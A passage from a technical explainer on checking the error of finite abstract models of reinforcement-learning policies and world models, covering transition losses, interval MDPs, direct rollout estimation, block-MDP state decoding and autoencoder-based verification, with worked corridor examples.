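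The forces on a molecule stay the same throughout a simulation, but an agent's dynamics change with its policy. A new policy can change both the visitation weights and the slow motions. The lag, clusters and test results therefore apply only to the policy that produced the rollouts, and the model needs testing again whenever the policy changes.

### Why rare failures can pass both tests

*Bridging Atomistic and Mesoscale Lithium Transport via Machine-Learned Force Fields* describes the Chapman–Kolmogorov test as the rigorous quantitative validation of an MSM. It is certainly a stronger test than checking for level timescales. Prinz and colleagues point out that level timescales do not prove that the clusters form a Markov chain, because the eigenvectors would also have to stay the same. But at very long lags the Chapman–Kolmogorov test always passes, even if the model's dynamics are poor,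 because the model has the right long-run share of time in each cluster.

More seriously, both sides of the comparison usually come from the same data. If no rollout contains a failure, the counted probability of failure is zero at every lag, and so is the probability given by every power of the matrix. The test then passes even though the model omits the failure.

A few recorded failures don't help much, because the test accepts any difference within the statistical uncertainty. Prinz and colleagues estimate the standard error of a counted probability p at lag kτ as √(k · p(1 − p)/N), where N is the number of counts. For p = 0.01, k = 50 and N = 1,000, this is 0.022. A model that predicted 0.03, three times the counted risk, would still be within one standard error of the data. Reducing that error to 0.001 would take about 495,000 counts from the starting cluster.

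Even very long simulations contain few rare events. *Linking time-series of single-molecule experiments with molecular dynamics simulations by machine learning* used about 400 microseconds of simulation of one small protein. The team set out to simulate folding, but the protein folded in only four of the eleven runs that started unfolded. The runs that started folded contained seven unfolding events, and an unfolding rate estimated from seven events has a standard error of about 38%.

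## Measuring the error after clustering

The worst-case bound from the corridor requires ε, the largest total variation distance within any cluster, which an analyst cannot determine from a finite set of rollouts. An average is easier to measure. Once the clustering is finished, the analyst can compare the finite model with rollouts held out of the counts.

### Transition loss and reward loss

*Distillation of RL Policies with Formal Guarantees via Variational Abstraction* (Delgrange, Nowé and Pérez, 2021) defines two such averages, called local losses. Its abstract states come from a trained autoencoder, but the definitions work with any rule that assigns every state to an abstract state, including k-means. Write c(s) for the cluster of state s, P(· | s, a) for the true distribution over the next cluster, and P̂(· | c(s), a) for the finite model's distribution. The transition loss Lₚ is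 the average total variation distance between these two distributions. The reward loss Lᵣ is the average absolute difference between the true reward in s and the finite model's reward in c(s). Both averages are over the states and actions that one policy visits in the long run.

In the corridor, the finite model stays in a cluster with probability 0.8. In eight of the ten cells, the agent always stays in its cluster, so the distance is 0.2. In cells 5 and 10 it always leaves, so the distance is 0.8. The transition loss is therefore 0.8 · 0.2 + 0.2 · 0.8 = 0.32, compared with a worst case of 0.8. The reward loss is zero because all cells in a cluster earn the same reward.

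### From the losses to a bound on values

Let E be the average difference between a state's true value and its cluster's value in the finite model. For a single state, this difference has three sources:

- The rewards may differ, which contributes Lᵣ on average.
- The value of the next state may be wrong, and γ discounts this error. One step of the policy leaves the long-run shares of the states unchanged, so the average contribution is γE.
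- The finite model may give the next clusters the wrong probabilities. If K is the gap between the highest and lowest values in the finite model, this contributes at most γKLₚ on average.

Adding these up gives E ≤ Lᵣ + γE + γKLₚ, and therefore

E ≤ (Lᵣ + γKLₚ) / (1 − γ)

Delgrange and colleagues state the bound with a constant computed from the finite model's rewards and transitions. In the corridor, this constant equals K, which is 6.09 − 3.91, or about 2.17. With γ = 0.9, the bound is 0.9 · 2.17 · 0.32 / 0.1, or about 6.3. The actual average error is 0.80. The bound is much larger because it adds up all errors as if they had the same sign. In the corridor, the errors partly cancel because the model makes the agent leave too early from some cells and too late from others.

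For reachability, Delgrange and colleagues use a discounted probability, in which reaching the target after t steps counts as γᵗ instead of 1. The average error is then at most γLₚ/(1 − γ). For reaching B in the corridor, the bound is 2.88, which is uninformative because the error can't exceed 1. The actual average error is 0.06.

### Estimating the transition loss

The definition of Lₚ contains the true distribution P(· | s, a), which nobody knows, and a continuous state rarely occurs twice. Delgrange and colleagues solve this by using the one successor that was observed. A distribution that puts all its probability on a single cluster c′ has a total variation distance of exactly 1 − P̂(c′ | c, a) from the finite model's distribution. On average over the possible successors, this is never smaller than the distance between P and P̂. With T held-out transitions, the estimate is therefore

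L̂ = (1/T) Σₜ [1 − P̂(cₜ₊₁ | cₜ, aₜ)]

It averages one minus the probability that the finite model gave to the cluster that came next. In the corridor this again gives 0.32, and the agreement is exact because the corridor is deterministic.

In a random environment the estimate can be far too high. Suppose a cluster has ten equally likely successors and the finite model gives each of them the correct probability of 0.1. The true loss is 0, but the estimate is 0.9. Delgrange and colleagues acknowledge this sensitivity to randomness and note that the true loss will often be lower than the estimate.

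An analyst can avoid the problem with a world model by restarting it from the same latent state as often as needed. In this example, sampling 100 successors per latent state reduces the average distance between their frequencies and P̂ from 0.9 to about 0.12, and sampling 10,000 reduces it to about 0.012. Delgrange and colleagues rule out repeated sampling in their setting, where the environment is unknown and cannot be restarted from an arbitrary state.

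The loss must be measured on new rollouts. If each cluster had only one recorded transition, the loss on those same transitions would be zero however poor the model is. Chemists cross-validate the VAMP-2 score for the same reason. New rollouts may also include an action that was never taken from a given cluster in the original rollouts. The model then has no prediction, and a cautious analyst would record a loss of 1.

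### How many transitions this takes

To estimate both losses to within α, with a probability of at most β of missing that accuracy, Delgrange and colleagues require

T ≥ ln(4/β) / (2α²)

transitions. For α = 0.01 and β = 0.05 this is 21,910. The number does not depend on how many clusters there are or how many dimensions the latent space has.

That is the number of transitions needed to estimate the losses. The value bound divides the losses by 1 − γ, so estimating the bound to within 0.01 in the corridor would take about 19 million transitions.

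The proof assumes that successive transitions are independent draws from the policy's long-run distribution, which Delgrange and colleagues justify only "in the limit". Transitions from one rollout are usually correlated. An agent that enters a part of a maze where little changes may stay there for hundreds of steps, and those transitions will all give much the same information about the error. One fix is to start many rollouts independently and treat the average loss of each rollout as a single observation. The same formula then applies, with the number of rollouts in place of the number of transitions.

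### One policy, and an average over its states

Even when Lₚ is known exactly, it measures the model's error only under the policy that produced the held-out rollouts. In the earlier braking example, the logged policy brakes only near the obstacle, and the finite model is exactly right about that policy, so the transition loss is zero. But the model checker chooses to coast everywhere. When the analyst runs that policy and measures again, the loss is 0.445, because the model is wrong by 0.89 on the half of the visits that are near the obstacle. The analyst therefore has to measure the loss after the model checker has chosen its policy, using fresh rollouts from that policy.

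The average can also hide a large error in a rarely visited state. If the average value error is at most E, the error in a state with long-run share d(s) is at most E/d(s). In the corridor, each cell has a share of 0.1, so the bound for a single cell is about 63, although all values lie between 0 and 10. In a continuous space, a single state usually has a share of zero, so the bound is infinite. *Wasserstein Auto-encoded MDPs* (Delgrange, Nowé and Pérez, 2023) uses the same division to bound how differently two states with the same abstract state can behave. The paper concludes that all such states behave alike when the losses are small, but for a state that the policy visits once in 10,000 steps, the division multiplies the loss by 10,000.

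Safety questions are usually about a particular starting situation. Delgrange, Avni and colleagues (2025), in *Composing Reinforcement Learning Policies, with Formal Guarantees*, prove a bound for this case. It assumes that the environment keeps returning to a reset state, from which each new episode begins. The error in the discounted reachability probability from the start is then at most

N · Lₚ / (1 − γ)

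where N is the average length of an episode. With 50-step episodes and γ = 0.99, this is 5,000 · Lₚ, so keeping the error below 0.004 would take a transition loss of at most 0.0000008.

The proof of the corridor's H · ε bound also gives a simpler bound for step-bounded queries such as `F<=50 "unsafe"`. The proof adds an error of at most ε at each step, and we can replace ε with the distance in the state that the system actually occupies at that step. Suppose every held-out rollout starts in the initial situation and lasts H steps, and let ℓ be the expected distance per step along such rollouts. The finite model's probability of failure within H steps is then wrong by at most H · ℓ. This bound needs no discount and applies to the initial situation. From cell 1 of the corridor, the distance is 0.2 at each of the first three steps, so the three-step bound is 0.6, compared with an actual error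 of 0.488. Over five steps, the rollout includes cell 5, and the bound rises to 1.6.

For an error of at most 0.004 over 50 steps, ℓ can be at most 0.00008, the same limit as for ε. Even if the finite model meets this limit, estimating ℓ to within 0.00008 would take more than 200 million rollouts if we use the same kind of inequality as above.

### Losses measured in practice

In 2021, Delgrange and colleagues measured the losses on five control tasks, including Cartpole and Lunar Lander, with between 512 and 65,536 abstract states. The estimated transition loss mostly ended up between 0.2 and 0.6. They write that these losses bound the average difference in value, but their theorem first multiplies the transition loss by γ/(1 − γ), which is 99 for a discount of 0.99. A loss of 0.2 gives a bound of about 20 on the error of a discounted probability, although that error cannot exceed 1.

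They do not expect the loss to reach zero because, as in the corridor, the finite model replaces certain moves with probabilities.

In their 2025 work, Delgrange, Avni and colleagues build controllers for environments made of rooms. They assume the map of the rooms is known but the dynamics inside them are not. An agent learns a small finite model and a policy for leaving a room in each of four directions, and a planner then chooses the direction to take in each room. They tested this in a grid world and in the video game Doom, both with moving adversaries. The estimated upper limits on the transition loss, at 95% confidence, ranged from 0.48 to 0.78 in the grid world and from 0.32 to 0.48 in Doom. With their discount factor of 0.99, this gives bounds on the average error of about 32 to 77, for quantities that cannot exceed 1.

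The table compares the values that the finite models predicted with those observed in the environment. It also gives the share of runs in which the agent reached its goal.

| Environment | Predicted value | Observed value | Goal reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doom, 8 adversaries | 0.242 | 0.234 | 89% |
| Doom, 14 adversaries | 0.165 | 0.167 | 78% |
| Doom, 20 adversaries | 0.087 | 0.069 | 39% |
| Grid, 9 rooms, 1 life point | 0.138 | 0.075 | 55% |
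| Grid, 9 rooms, 3 life points | 0.434 | 0.010 | 70% |
| Grid, 25 rooms, 3 life points | 0.176 | 0.008 | 49% |

The predictions are good for Doom but poor for the grid world, where one is off by a factor of more than 40. The bounds are uninformative in both environments. The losses are a better guide to the prediction error because they are generally higher in the grid world, so an analyst could still use them to compare clusterings.

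The last column also shows how far a discounted value can be from a probability. In the first row, the agent succeeds in 89% of runs, but a success after 133 steps counts for only 0.26. Such values cannot be used to check a requirement that the probability of failure be at most 0.01.

Composing the rooms changes which states the agent visits, because it may start anywhere in a room during training, while the finished controller enters through particular doors. The loss was therefore averaged over different states from those the controller visits. Delgrange, Avni and colleagues prove that the guarantees for single rooms still carry over to the whole environment if, in each room, the controller visits only states that the room's own policy keeps visiting in training, and if the finite models correctly describe where the agent enters. The theorem bounds the total error by the rooms' losses times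 a constant, but it does not give the constant.

In his 2026 paper, Delgrange calls current estimators of abstraction error "conservative and often static". By "static" he means that they assume a fixed data distribution or a fully explored state space, although the policy keeps changing. His example is a delivery robot trained mainly in one corridor of a warehouse. The robot finds a rarely used shortcut that appears to offer a high reward, and its world model predicts that the route is safe because the forklifts there never appeared in its training data. Delgrange proposes updating error estimates as new data arrive and marking such routes as uncertified. This is a research agenda, and the paper contains no algorithm for it.

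### Intervals in place of frequencies

The losses measure all the errors of a finite model together. A different approach deals with counting error alone, by giving the model checker a range for each probability. If N visits to a cluster were independent, Hoeffding's inequality would place each true probability within

√( ln(2/β) / (2N) )

of the counted frequency, with confidence 1 − β. In the example from the first section, 30 of 40 visits to cluster 1 led to cluster 2, and 10 led to the unsafe cluster 3. At 95% confidence the margin is 0.21, so the probability of moving to cluster 3 lies between about 0.04 and 0.46.

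The result is an interval MDP. Starre and colleagues describe it in their survey under the name bounded-parameter MDP, and they explain it as a game against an adversary who picks the transition probabilities from within the intervals. To find the worst case, the step-by-step calculation from the first section gains a second maximum:

pₖ(c) = maxₐ max_P Σ_c′ P(c′) · pₖ₋₁(c′)

The inner maximum is easy to compute. The adversary first gives every successor its lower probability limit, then assigns the remaining probability to the most dangerous successors first, up to their upper limits. According to Starre and colleagues, finding the best policy against an adversary is NP-hard for arbitrary sets of possible models, but takes polynomial time if the adversary can choose the probabilities separately for each state and action, as it can here.

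In the example, the counted frequencies gave a probability of 0.44 of reaching the unsafe cluster within three steps. Replacing the frequencies with intervals gives a range of 0.07 to 0.71. With 4,000 visits in the same proportions, the range would shrink to 0.40–0.47.

These figures apply to one interval at a time. A model with 200 clusters and 3 actions has 120,000 possible transitions, and all their intervals must hold at once. Dividing β by 120,000 guarantees this, but it raises the margin for 40 visits from 0.21 to 0.44.

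### Transitions that no rollout contains

Intervals make the largest difference for transitions that never occurred. Counting gives them a probability of 0, so a model checker treats them as impossible. But if a transition has probability p, the chance of not seeing it in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Because ln 0.05 is about −3, this chance falls below 5% only when p exceeds roughly 3/n, which is therefore the upper limit at 95% confidence. After 40 visits without a failure, the failure probability could still be 0.07.

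If no rollout tried an action in a cluster, the probability of moving to each successor gets the interval from 0 to 1. If the controller can take that action, `Pmax=?` for failure is computed as if the action always fails. Including the action reflects the missing data better than leaving it out, but it can easily raise the computed failure probability to 1.

The limits on failure probability add up over a long query. Suppose the rollouts contain no failures and the requirement is a failure probability of at most 0.01 within 50 steps. The limit per step must then be about 0.0002, which requires 15,000 visits to every safe cluster that the policy can reach. With 200 such clusters, that is at least 3 million transitions. The adversary can assume the highest possible failure probability in every cluster at once, even though the data as a whole make that very unlikely.

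### Why the samples are not independent

Hoeffding's inequality assumes that visits to a cluster are independent draws from one distribution. Clustering can violate this assumption, as the earlier two-state example showed. In their survey, Starre and colleagues explain the problem by treating the cluster as an incomplete observation. The agent sees only the cluster, while the hidden latent state depends on what happened before and determines what happens next. Changing the policy during data collection also shifts the cluster's transition probabilities.

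Starre and colleagues list several analyses that simply assume independent samples. They criticise one, by Ortner and colleagues, for applying an inequality that is valid only for independent samples to data that abstraction has made dependent.

Starre and colleagues' own remedy uses martingales, which are sequences whose next change has an expected value of zero given everything so far. Let Xᵢ be 1 if the i-th visit leads to cluster c′ and 0 otherwise, and let pᵢ be the true probability of moving to c′ from the latent state on that visit. pᵢ may depend on all earlier visits, but given the latent state, Xᵢ has an expected value of pᵢ, so Xᵢ − pᵢ has an expected value of zero whatever came before. The running total of these differences is therefore a martingale, and inequalities much like Hoeffding's can limit how far it drifts. Starre and colleagues used this to extend R-MAX, an established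 learning algorithm, to abstracted states, and describe the result as the first finite-sample analysis of model-based reinforcement learning with abstraction.

An interval MDP can therefore keep the same margins, but each interval covers the average of the pᵢ over the visits, not the probability for any particular state.

### Why intervals do not cover aggregation error

After 10,000 visits to cluster A of the corridor, the interval for the probability of moving to B would be about 0.19 to 0.21. The worst-case calculation would then put the probability of reaching B within three steps between 0.46 and 0.51, although the true probability from cell 1 is 0.

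An analyst who knew ε could widen every interval by that amount so that the worst case also covered aggregation error. Starre and colleagues suggest using robust methods this way for abstractions whose ε can be estimated. In the corridor, ε is 0.8, so the widened interval would run from 0 to 1.

The measured transition loss is an average, so it cannot replace ε here. It does limit how often large errors occur. If the average distance is 0.001, the distance can exceed 0.01 on at most 10% of visits. But the adversary looks for the worst state, and even when the average is small, that state could be the one just before a collision.

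The survey also mentions RAAM, an algorithm that builds a robust model directly from an abstraction and the original MDP. Its guarantees resemble the known bounds for approximate abstraction, but it can't run without the original MDP. Starre and colleagues note that work of this kind has so far covered only the case of unlimited data.

### Checking one policy directly

If the question concerns one fixed policy, the analyst can skip the finite model. Run the policy n times from the initial situation for 50 steps, and record for each rollout whether it reached an unsafe state. The share of failures estimates the probability in question, and by Hoeffding's inequality it is within α of the true value with confidence 1 − β if

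n ≥ ln(2/β) / (2α²)

For an accuracy of 0.01 at 95% confidence, this is 18,445 rollouts, or about 920,000 steps. The rollouts are independent as long as each starts afresh. The steps within a rollout may depend on each other in any way, so the Markov property is not needed.

Fewer rollouts are enough when failures are rare. If 299 rollouts contain no failures, the failure probability is at most 0.01, again at 95% confidence. The same bound holds if 1,000 rollouts contain at most four failures, provided the analyst fixed the number of rollouts beforehand. The 299 rollouts contain about 15,000 steps, as many as the interval MDP needed for each cluster.

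The corresponding bound from the transition loss looks just as poor. To certify the same requirement through H · ℓ, the analyst needs both a finite model that is almost exact along the rollouts and hundreds of millions of rollouts to confirm that accuracy. A direct estimate is better in every respect for one policy, one starting situation and one time limit.

### When a finite model is worth its cost

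Direct estimation loses its advantage when the policy is not given. With 200 clusters and 3 actions, there are 3²⁰⁰, or about 10⁹⁵, ways to assign an action to each cluster, which is too many to simulate. A model checker can find the most dangerous policy in the finite model within seconds or minutes, and the analyst can then run that policy in simulation and count its failures. If it fails in 20% of rollouts, the danger is real even if the clusters are poor. If it never fails, another policy may still be worse, because the finite model may have ranked the policies wrongly.

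Suppose a very rare failure requires four transitions in a row, each with a probability of 0.03. It occurs in about one of 1.2 million attempts, so a direct estimate would need millions of rollouts. The finite model instead multiplies estimates of the four probabilities. About 4,500 independent visits to each of the four clusters are enough to estimate each probability to within 0.005. The multiplication is valid only if the chance of the next transition does not depend on how the system reached the cluster. Tests at longer lags can check this for two or three of the transitions, but there will be too few complete failures to check all four.

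With a finite model, the analyst can also check properties that have no time limit, which no finite rollout can settle. The model gives the failure probability from each of 200 clusters at once, while direct estimation would need a separate set of rollouts for each cluster. The analyst can also see which clusters lead to a failure, which can help explain it.

### The environment or the world model

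Each of these measurements concerns the system that produced the rollouts.

| Method | With rollouts from the environment | With rollouts from the world model |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out transition loss | World-model, aggregation and counting error together, on average for one policy | Aggregation and counting error, on average for one policy |
| Probability intervals | Counting error in the real transition frequencies | Counting error in the imagined transition frequencies |
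| Direct estimate | Failure probability of one policy in the environment | Failure probability of the same policy in the world model |

The transition loss is the most flexible of the three because the counts and the held-out rollouts can come from different sources. An analyst can build the finite model from millions of imagined transitions, which take little compute to generate, and then measure its loss on real ones. If the world model predicts jumps that never happen, the finite model assigns too little probability to the real successors and the loss rises. The step-bounded version also covers an encoder that maps different situations to the same latent state, because its proof still holds if s is the entire rollout history and not just the latent state.

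The labels need to be handled separately because all the reachability bounds assume that every state in a cluster has the cluster's label. Delgrange and colleagues guarantee this by reserving part of each abstract state for the label. With k-means, the analyst can use the simulator's collision signal to split every cluster into a safe and an unsafe part. If the labels of imagined rollouts miss a collision, the transition loss, the intervals and the direct estimate will all miss it too.

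## Two settings in which the finite model comes with a proof

Held-out rollouts measure a finite model's average error under one policy. A proof of its worst-case error also has to cover states that no rollout visited, which requires an assumption about how those states behave. Two kinds of assumption have worked. The first is that the environment has finitely many states and only its observations vary without limit. The second is that the state is continuous but the dynamics are regular enough to bound where every point in a region can go.

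### Finitely many hidden states

A block MDP is an environment with finitely many hidden states. Each state produces observations at random, and no observation can come from two different states. For example, a game might have 50 rooms and show the player photographs of the current room. The lighting and camera angle vary at random, but each photograph identifies its room. There are endlessly many possible photographs, but the next room depends only on the current room and the action, so grouping the photographs by room gives a probabilistic bisimulation with ε = 0.

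The difficulty is finding those groups, since photographs of one room can look very different. Du, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2019), in *Provably efficient RL with Rich Observations via Latent State Decoding*, a different team from the one behind DeepCruiser, do not compare the observations themselves. They train a network to look at an observation x′ and predict which hidden state and action came just before it. The training target is a list with a 1 for the pair that occurred and 0 for all others, and training minimises the squared error. The best possible prediction is then a list of probabilities,

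b(s, a | s′) = p(s′ | s, a) · ν(s, a) / Σ p(s′ | s̃, ã) · ν(s̃, ã)

where p gives the true transition probabilities, ν(s, a) is the share of each pair in the data, and the sum runs over all pairs. The observation x′ appears nowhere on the right-hand side, only its hidden state s′. An ideal network therefore gives every photograph of a room the same output vector, and clustering those vectors recovers the rooms.

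This works only if different hidden states have different vectors. The separation condition requires that, with all previous pairs equally common, the absolute differences between the coordinates of any two hidden states' vectors add up to at least γ > 0. The largest possible γ is 2, which deterministic transitions always reach because each pair then leads to only one state.

Du and colleagues give an example with two previous states and one action. State 1 leads to room X or room Y with probability 0.5 each, and state 2 leads to X with probability 0.1 and to Y with probability 0.9. If the two previous states are equally common, an observation of X came from state 1 with probability 0.5/0.6 = 0.83, and an observation of Y with probability 0.5/1.4 = 0.36. The two vectors of probabilities over previous states are 0.95 apart. If state 2 makes up only 1% of the data, the probabilities for state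 1 become 0.998 and 0.982, and the distance falls to 0.03. The guarantee therefore also depends on how well the agent can reach every state. Let μ be the highest probability with which any policy can reach the hardest-to-reach state.

The condition excludes some situations that matter for safety. Suppose each stretch of road is icy with probability 0.1, whatever the car did before. The icy and dry versions of a stretch then have identical vectors, because nothing in the past predicts which one occurs. The method therefore merges them, even though braking may work only on the dry one. Du and colleagues prove that collecting the data differently cannot separate two such states.

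### How the proof proceeds

The PCID algorithm assumes that each episode has H steps, with K available actions and at most M hidden states at each step. The algorithm and its proof both work through the episode one step at a time.

1. Suppose that the clusters for the previous step are correct up to a small error, and that for each of them the algorithm has a policy that reaches it. This holds at the first step because every episode starts in the same state.
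2. Run these policies, add one random action, and train the network on the results. Every hidden state that comes next occurs with some minimum frequency, so a small average error implies a small error for each of them.
3. Apart from a small fraction of observations, two observations of the same hidden state now have vectors at most 0.02 · μγ/(MK) apart. For two different hidden states the distance is at least 0.31 · μγ/(MK). Pick any vector, group everything within a threshold between these two distances, and repeat with the remaining vectors. Each group then matches one hidden state.
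4. Count the transitions between clusters. Then compute the policy most likely to reach each new cluster, with the same step-by-step calculation that a model checker uses for `Pmax=?`, and go on to the next step.

The clusters therefore match the hidden states one to one, with a probability that the user chooses. If the network misreads a fraction ε_f of the observations of each state, and the absolute errors in each row of transition probabilities add up to at most ε_p, the computed policy reaches its target with a probability within 2H(ε_f + ε_p) of the best possible. This resembles the H · ε bound from the corridor, with an extra term for misread observations.

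In the theorem, the threshold is γ/(30MK). If μ is below about 0.1, this threshold is larger than the gap in step 3, so the formula is probably missing a factor of μ.

Leaving out constants and some logarithms, each step needs about

M⁴K⁴H · log|G| / (ε · μ³ · γ²)

episodes to train the network and M²KH² / (μ · ε²) to count the transitions. Here |G| is the number of candidate networks and ε is the permitted shortfall in the probability of reaching a state. The number of possible observations does not appear, which is the main achievement. However, ε can be at most of the order of μ³γ/(M⁴K³H). At that limit, halving μ multiplies the number of episodes for counting by 128. Deterministic transitions need far fewer, about M²K²H · log|G| in total.

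### The combination lock

Du and colleagues tested PCID on a simulated combination lock with H levels, three hidden states per level and four actions. Two of the states at each level are good. From each of these, two actions lead to a good state at the next level and two lead to a dead end that lasts for the rest of the episode. An agent can earn the reward at the last level only if it avoids the dead end, which a random agent does about once in a million episodes when there are 20 levels.

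In one version, an observation consists of three bits that show the hidden state and H random bits, so the block assumption holds. Ordinary Q-learning, which saw the hidden states, could not solve locks with 15 or more levels within 100,000 episodes. PCID saw only the observations and needed about five times as many episodes as a near-optimal algorithm that saw the hidden states. The number of episodes grew roughly in proportion to H, which is better than the theorem predicts.

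A second version adds Gaussian noise to the bits that show the state, so observations of different states can overlap. PCID worked when the noise had a standard deviation of 0.1 or 0.2. At 0.3, it failed on a 40-level lock with random transitions when it used linear functions, and at 30 levels when it used small neural networks. If the three states are equally likely, even an ideal decoder misclassifies about 2% of single observations at that noise level, so it has about an even chance of making at least one mistake over 40 levels.

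These experiments used k-means instead of the threshold method and reused the same episodes for training, clustering and counting, whereas the theorem requires fresh ones. They therefore show that the idea is practical but do not test the exact algorithm the theorem covers. PCID failed when given too few clusters, but extra clusters did little harm. The team judged success by the reward and did not report the error in the counted probabilities.

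### Why a continuous state breaks the proof

Suppose a robot on a line starts from a whole-number position and lands at most 1 unit away, with a probability density that falls linearly from 1 at the starting point to 0 at a distance of 1. If all starting points are equally common, a robot at 3.2 came from 3 with probability 0.8 and from 4 with probability 0.2. For a robot at 3.3, the probabilities are 0.7 and 0.3. Nearby positions have nearly equal probability vectors, so the vectors form a continuous curve with no gap where a threshold could separate them.

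Treating each interval of length 0.1 as a hidden state does not create a gap, because positions just left and right of a border still have almost the same vector. Positions within one interval also behave differently, so there is aggregation error again. If instead every exact position counts as a state, M is infinite and γ is zero. μ is also zero, because the robot reaches any exact position with probability zero. The bound has γ and μ in its denominator, so it becomes infinite. The theorem may therefore apply to a world model of a board game, but not to one of a robot arm.

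### Persistent noise, one trajectory, no actions

In a block MDP, the lighting would have to change independently from one photograph to the next, but real weather lasts for hours. *Learning a Fast Mixing Exogenous Block MDP Using a Single Trajectory* (Levine, Stone and Zhang, 2024) allows noise that persists, provided it evolves independently of the agent's actions. Its algorithm, STEEL, also learns from one continuous run, without resetting the environment. However, it requires that the hidden transitions be deterministic, that every hidden state be reachable from every other, and that the user know an upper limit on the mixing time, the number of steps after which the present noise has little influence on later noise.

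STEEL repeats a fixed list of actions. With finitely many states and deterministic transitions, the agent must eventually enter a cycle of states, so the algorithm can collect many observations from each position in the cycle. It spaces the samples from each position at least one mixing time apart. To test whether two positions are the same hidden state, it trains a classifier to tell their observations apart and merges the positions if the classifier fails. Each new list of actions is certain to take the agent outside the part of the environment that STEEL has already mapped, so the map grows until it is complete.

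The number of steps STEEL needs does not depend on how many forms the noise can take. In one test, the observation showed nine copies of a maze with 68 positions, and the agent controlled only one of them. The other eight together had about 5 × 10¹⁴ possible configurations. STEEL found the correct map in all 20 runs with identical settings, using about 41 million steps per run. According to Levine and colleagues, earlier methods without such a guarantee took only 1,000 to 10,000 steps on this maze. The task was easier than learning from real images because each candidate classifier read just one bit of the observation.

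The word "noise" is misleading for safety questions. A pedestrian who walks without regard to the car counts as noise, so the finite model would leave out the pedestrian's position, and nobody could label its states as collision or no collision. A collision that stopped the car would also violate the assumption that noise never affects the controllable state.

Video recordings are harder still, because they do not show the actions. *Offline Action-Free Learning of Ex-BMDPs by Comparing Diverse Datasets* (Levine, Stone and Zhang, 2025) cites a 2024 proof by Misra and others that persistent noise makes the hidden states impossible to learn from such data in general. The video does not show which movements the agent controls. The paper's algorithm, CRAFT, avoids this problem by comparing recordings of two agents that behave differently, since things that neither agent controls move the same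 way in both sets.

CRAFT trains a network to estimate, for each pair of successive observations, the odds that it came from agent A rather than agent B. In the paper's test, the hidden state is 0 or 1, agent A chooses the next state at random, and agent B keeps the current state with probability 0.75. The log odds are ln(0.5/0.75) = −0.41 when the state stays the same and ln(0.5/0.25) = 0.69 when it changes, so the pairs form two clusters 1.10 apart. CRAFT uses such clusters to separate the possible successors of each state in turn, then merges successors that a classifier cannot tell apart.

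The required amount of data grows with 1/α⁴, where α is the smallest such distance. If agent B kept its state 55% of the time, α would be 0.20 and the bound would be about 900 times as large. In the test, with 30-step episodes and 128-bit observations, CRAFT identified the hidden state correctly 97.7% of the time with 1,000 recordings per agent and more than 99.9% of the time with 5,000. A simpler method, which picked the bits that best revealed the agent, became less accurate with more data, falling from 87.4% with 500 recordings to 82.1% with 5,000.

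CRAFT's clusters have no action labels, but a model checker can correctly treat each successor as a choice, because the transitions are deterministic and the theorem requires every possible transition to occur in the data. This treatment was wrong for the Atari clusters, where the agent could not always choose the next cluster.

| Algorithm | Hidden transitions | Noise in the observations | Data |
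|---|---|---|---|
| PCID | May be random | Independent at every step | Many episodes from the same starting state |
| STEEL | Deterministic | May persist, with a known limit on the mixing time | One continuous run |
| CRAFT | Deterministic | May persist | Recordings of two different agents, without actions |

### Cells in an autoencoder's latent space

*Verification of Unknown Dynamical Systems via Autoencoder Latent Space* (Reed, Laurenti and Lahijanian, 2025) studies a system with a continuous state and does not assume hidden blocks. The system follows a fixed but unknown rule x(k+1) = f(x(k)), without noise. Any controller is part of f, so there are no actions left to choose. The data are independent pairs of a state and its successor. The system must reach a goal region while staying inside a given domain and avoiding unsafe regions.

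An encoder first compresses the state to two numbers. This loses information, so one latent point can have several successors. In an example from the paper, the state is (x, y), the encoder keeps only the sum z = x + y, and the next sum is 1.1x. The states (0, 1) and (1, 0) both have z = 1, but the first leads to 0 and the second to 1.1. Reed and colleagues keep the whole set of possible successors, because counting transitions would average over such cases.

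They build the finite model in three steps.

1. They map the domain, goal and unsafe regions into the latent space. To map an unsafe region, they sample points from it, encode them, draw the smallest convex shape around the results, and enlarge it by a safety margin. They do the opposite for the goal and keep only latent points that no state outside the goal can produce.
2. They divide the latent domain into rectangular cells, with smaller cells near the borders of these regions. One extra state, labelled unsafe, stands for everything outside the domain.
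3. For each cell, they compute a region that contains every possible successor of every point in the cell. The model gets a transition to each cell that overlaps this region.

The third step uses Gaussian process regression, which returns a prediction and an uncertainty σ that is usually larger far from the data. An extra coordinate c stands for the information the encoder lost, so each combination of z and c has a single successor. The true successor differs from the prediction by at most σB in each direction, where B limits how irregular the dynamics can be. Suppose the predictions for one cell range from 0.30 to 0.42 along one direction, and the error is at most 0.05. All successors then lie between 0.25 and 0.47 in that direction. If the cells are 0.1 wide, the finite model includes transitions to the three cells between 0.2 and 0.5, even if no recorded transition ended in some of them.

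Each output of the encoder is a convex function of the state. Further restrictions on the encoder's layers ensure that the successors of a latent point form a connected set if f is continuous, so a lower and an upper limit can describe that set without including large gaps.

### Three possible answers

The finite model lists possible transitions but gives them no probabilities. A model checker returns "satisfies" for a cell if every path from it meets the requirement, "violates" if none does, and "undecided" if only some do. For the corridor's two clusters, this method would allow an agent in A to stay there or move to B. The model checker would therefore return "undecided" on whether an agent in A reaches B within three steps. The counted model gave 0.488 for cell 1, where the true answer is no.

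The theorem covers only the answer "satisfies". The finite model is an over-approximation of the system, so a requirement that holds on all of the model's paths also holds for the system. The answer "violates" does not prove that the system violates the requirement, because the latent version of an unsafe region is larger than the region itself. In one test, about 40% of trajectories that started in "violates" cells hit the obstacle, and the rest reached the goal safely.

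Reed and colleagues give a confidence of at least 99.99%, but this covers only the sampling that maps the regions into the latent space. The result also requires a valid limit B. They suggest deriving B from a Lipschitz constant, which limits how fast the successor can change with the state, but if the dynamics are unknown, this constant must itself be assumed or estimated. They also assume that the true dynamics are extremely close to a function that their regression method can represent. Such a function always exists for continuous dynamics, but its B can be arbitrarily large.

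The printed formula for the safety margin is also unreliable in high dimensions. For example, if an encoder keeps only the first two coordinates of points in a 26-dimensional ball of radius 1, its true image is a disc of radius 1. Of 500,000 points drawn uniformly from the ball, most likely none will land more than 0.85 from the disc's centre. The formula gives a margin of about 0.0002, which is far too small to cover that gap. The team's own tests used only physically consistent states, which vary in far fewer directions, so the problem is probably much smaller there.

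### Results on the 3D and 6D systems

The 3D system spirals in towards the origin, where the goal lies. The 6D system adds three coordinates that are functions of the third coordinate, so it contains no new information. The 26D system is a simulated robot steered by a neural network, and its state consists of a two-dimensional position and 24 distance readings.

Reed and colleagues report the share of the latent area that satisfies the requirement, but they do not divide the rest into "violates" and "undecided". The undecided share is therefore at most the remainder.

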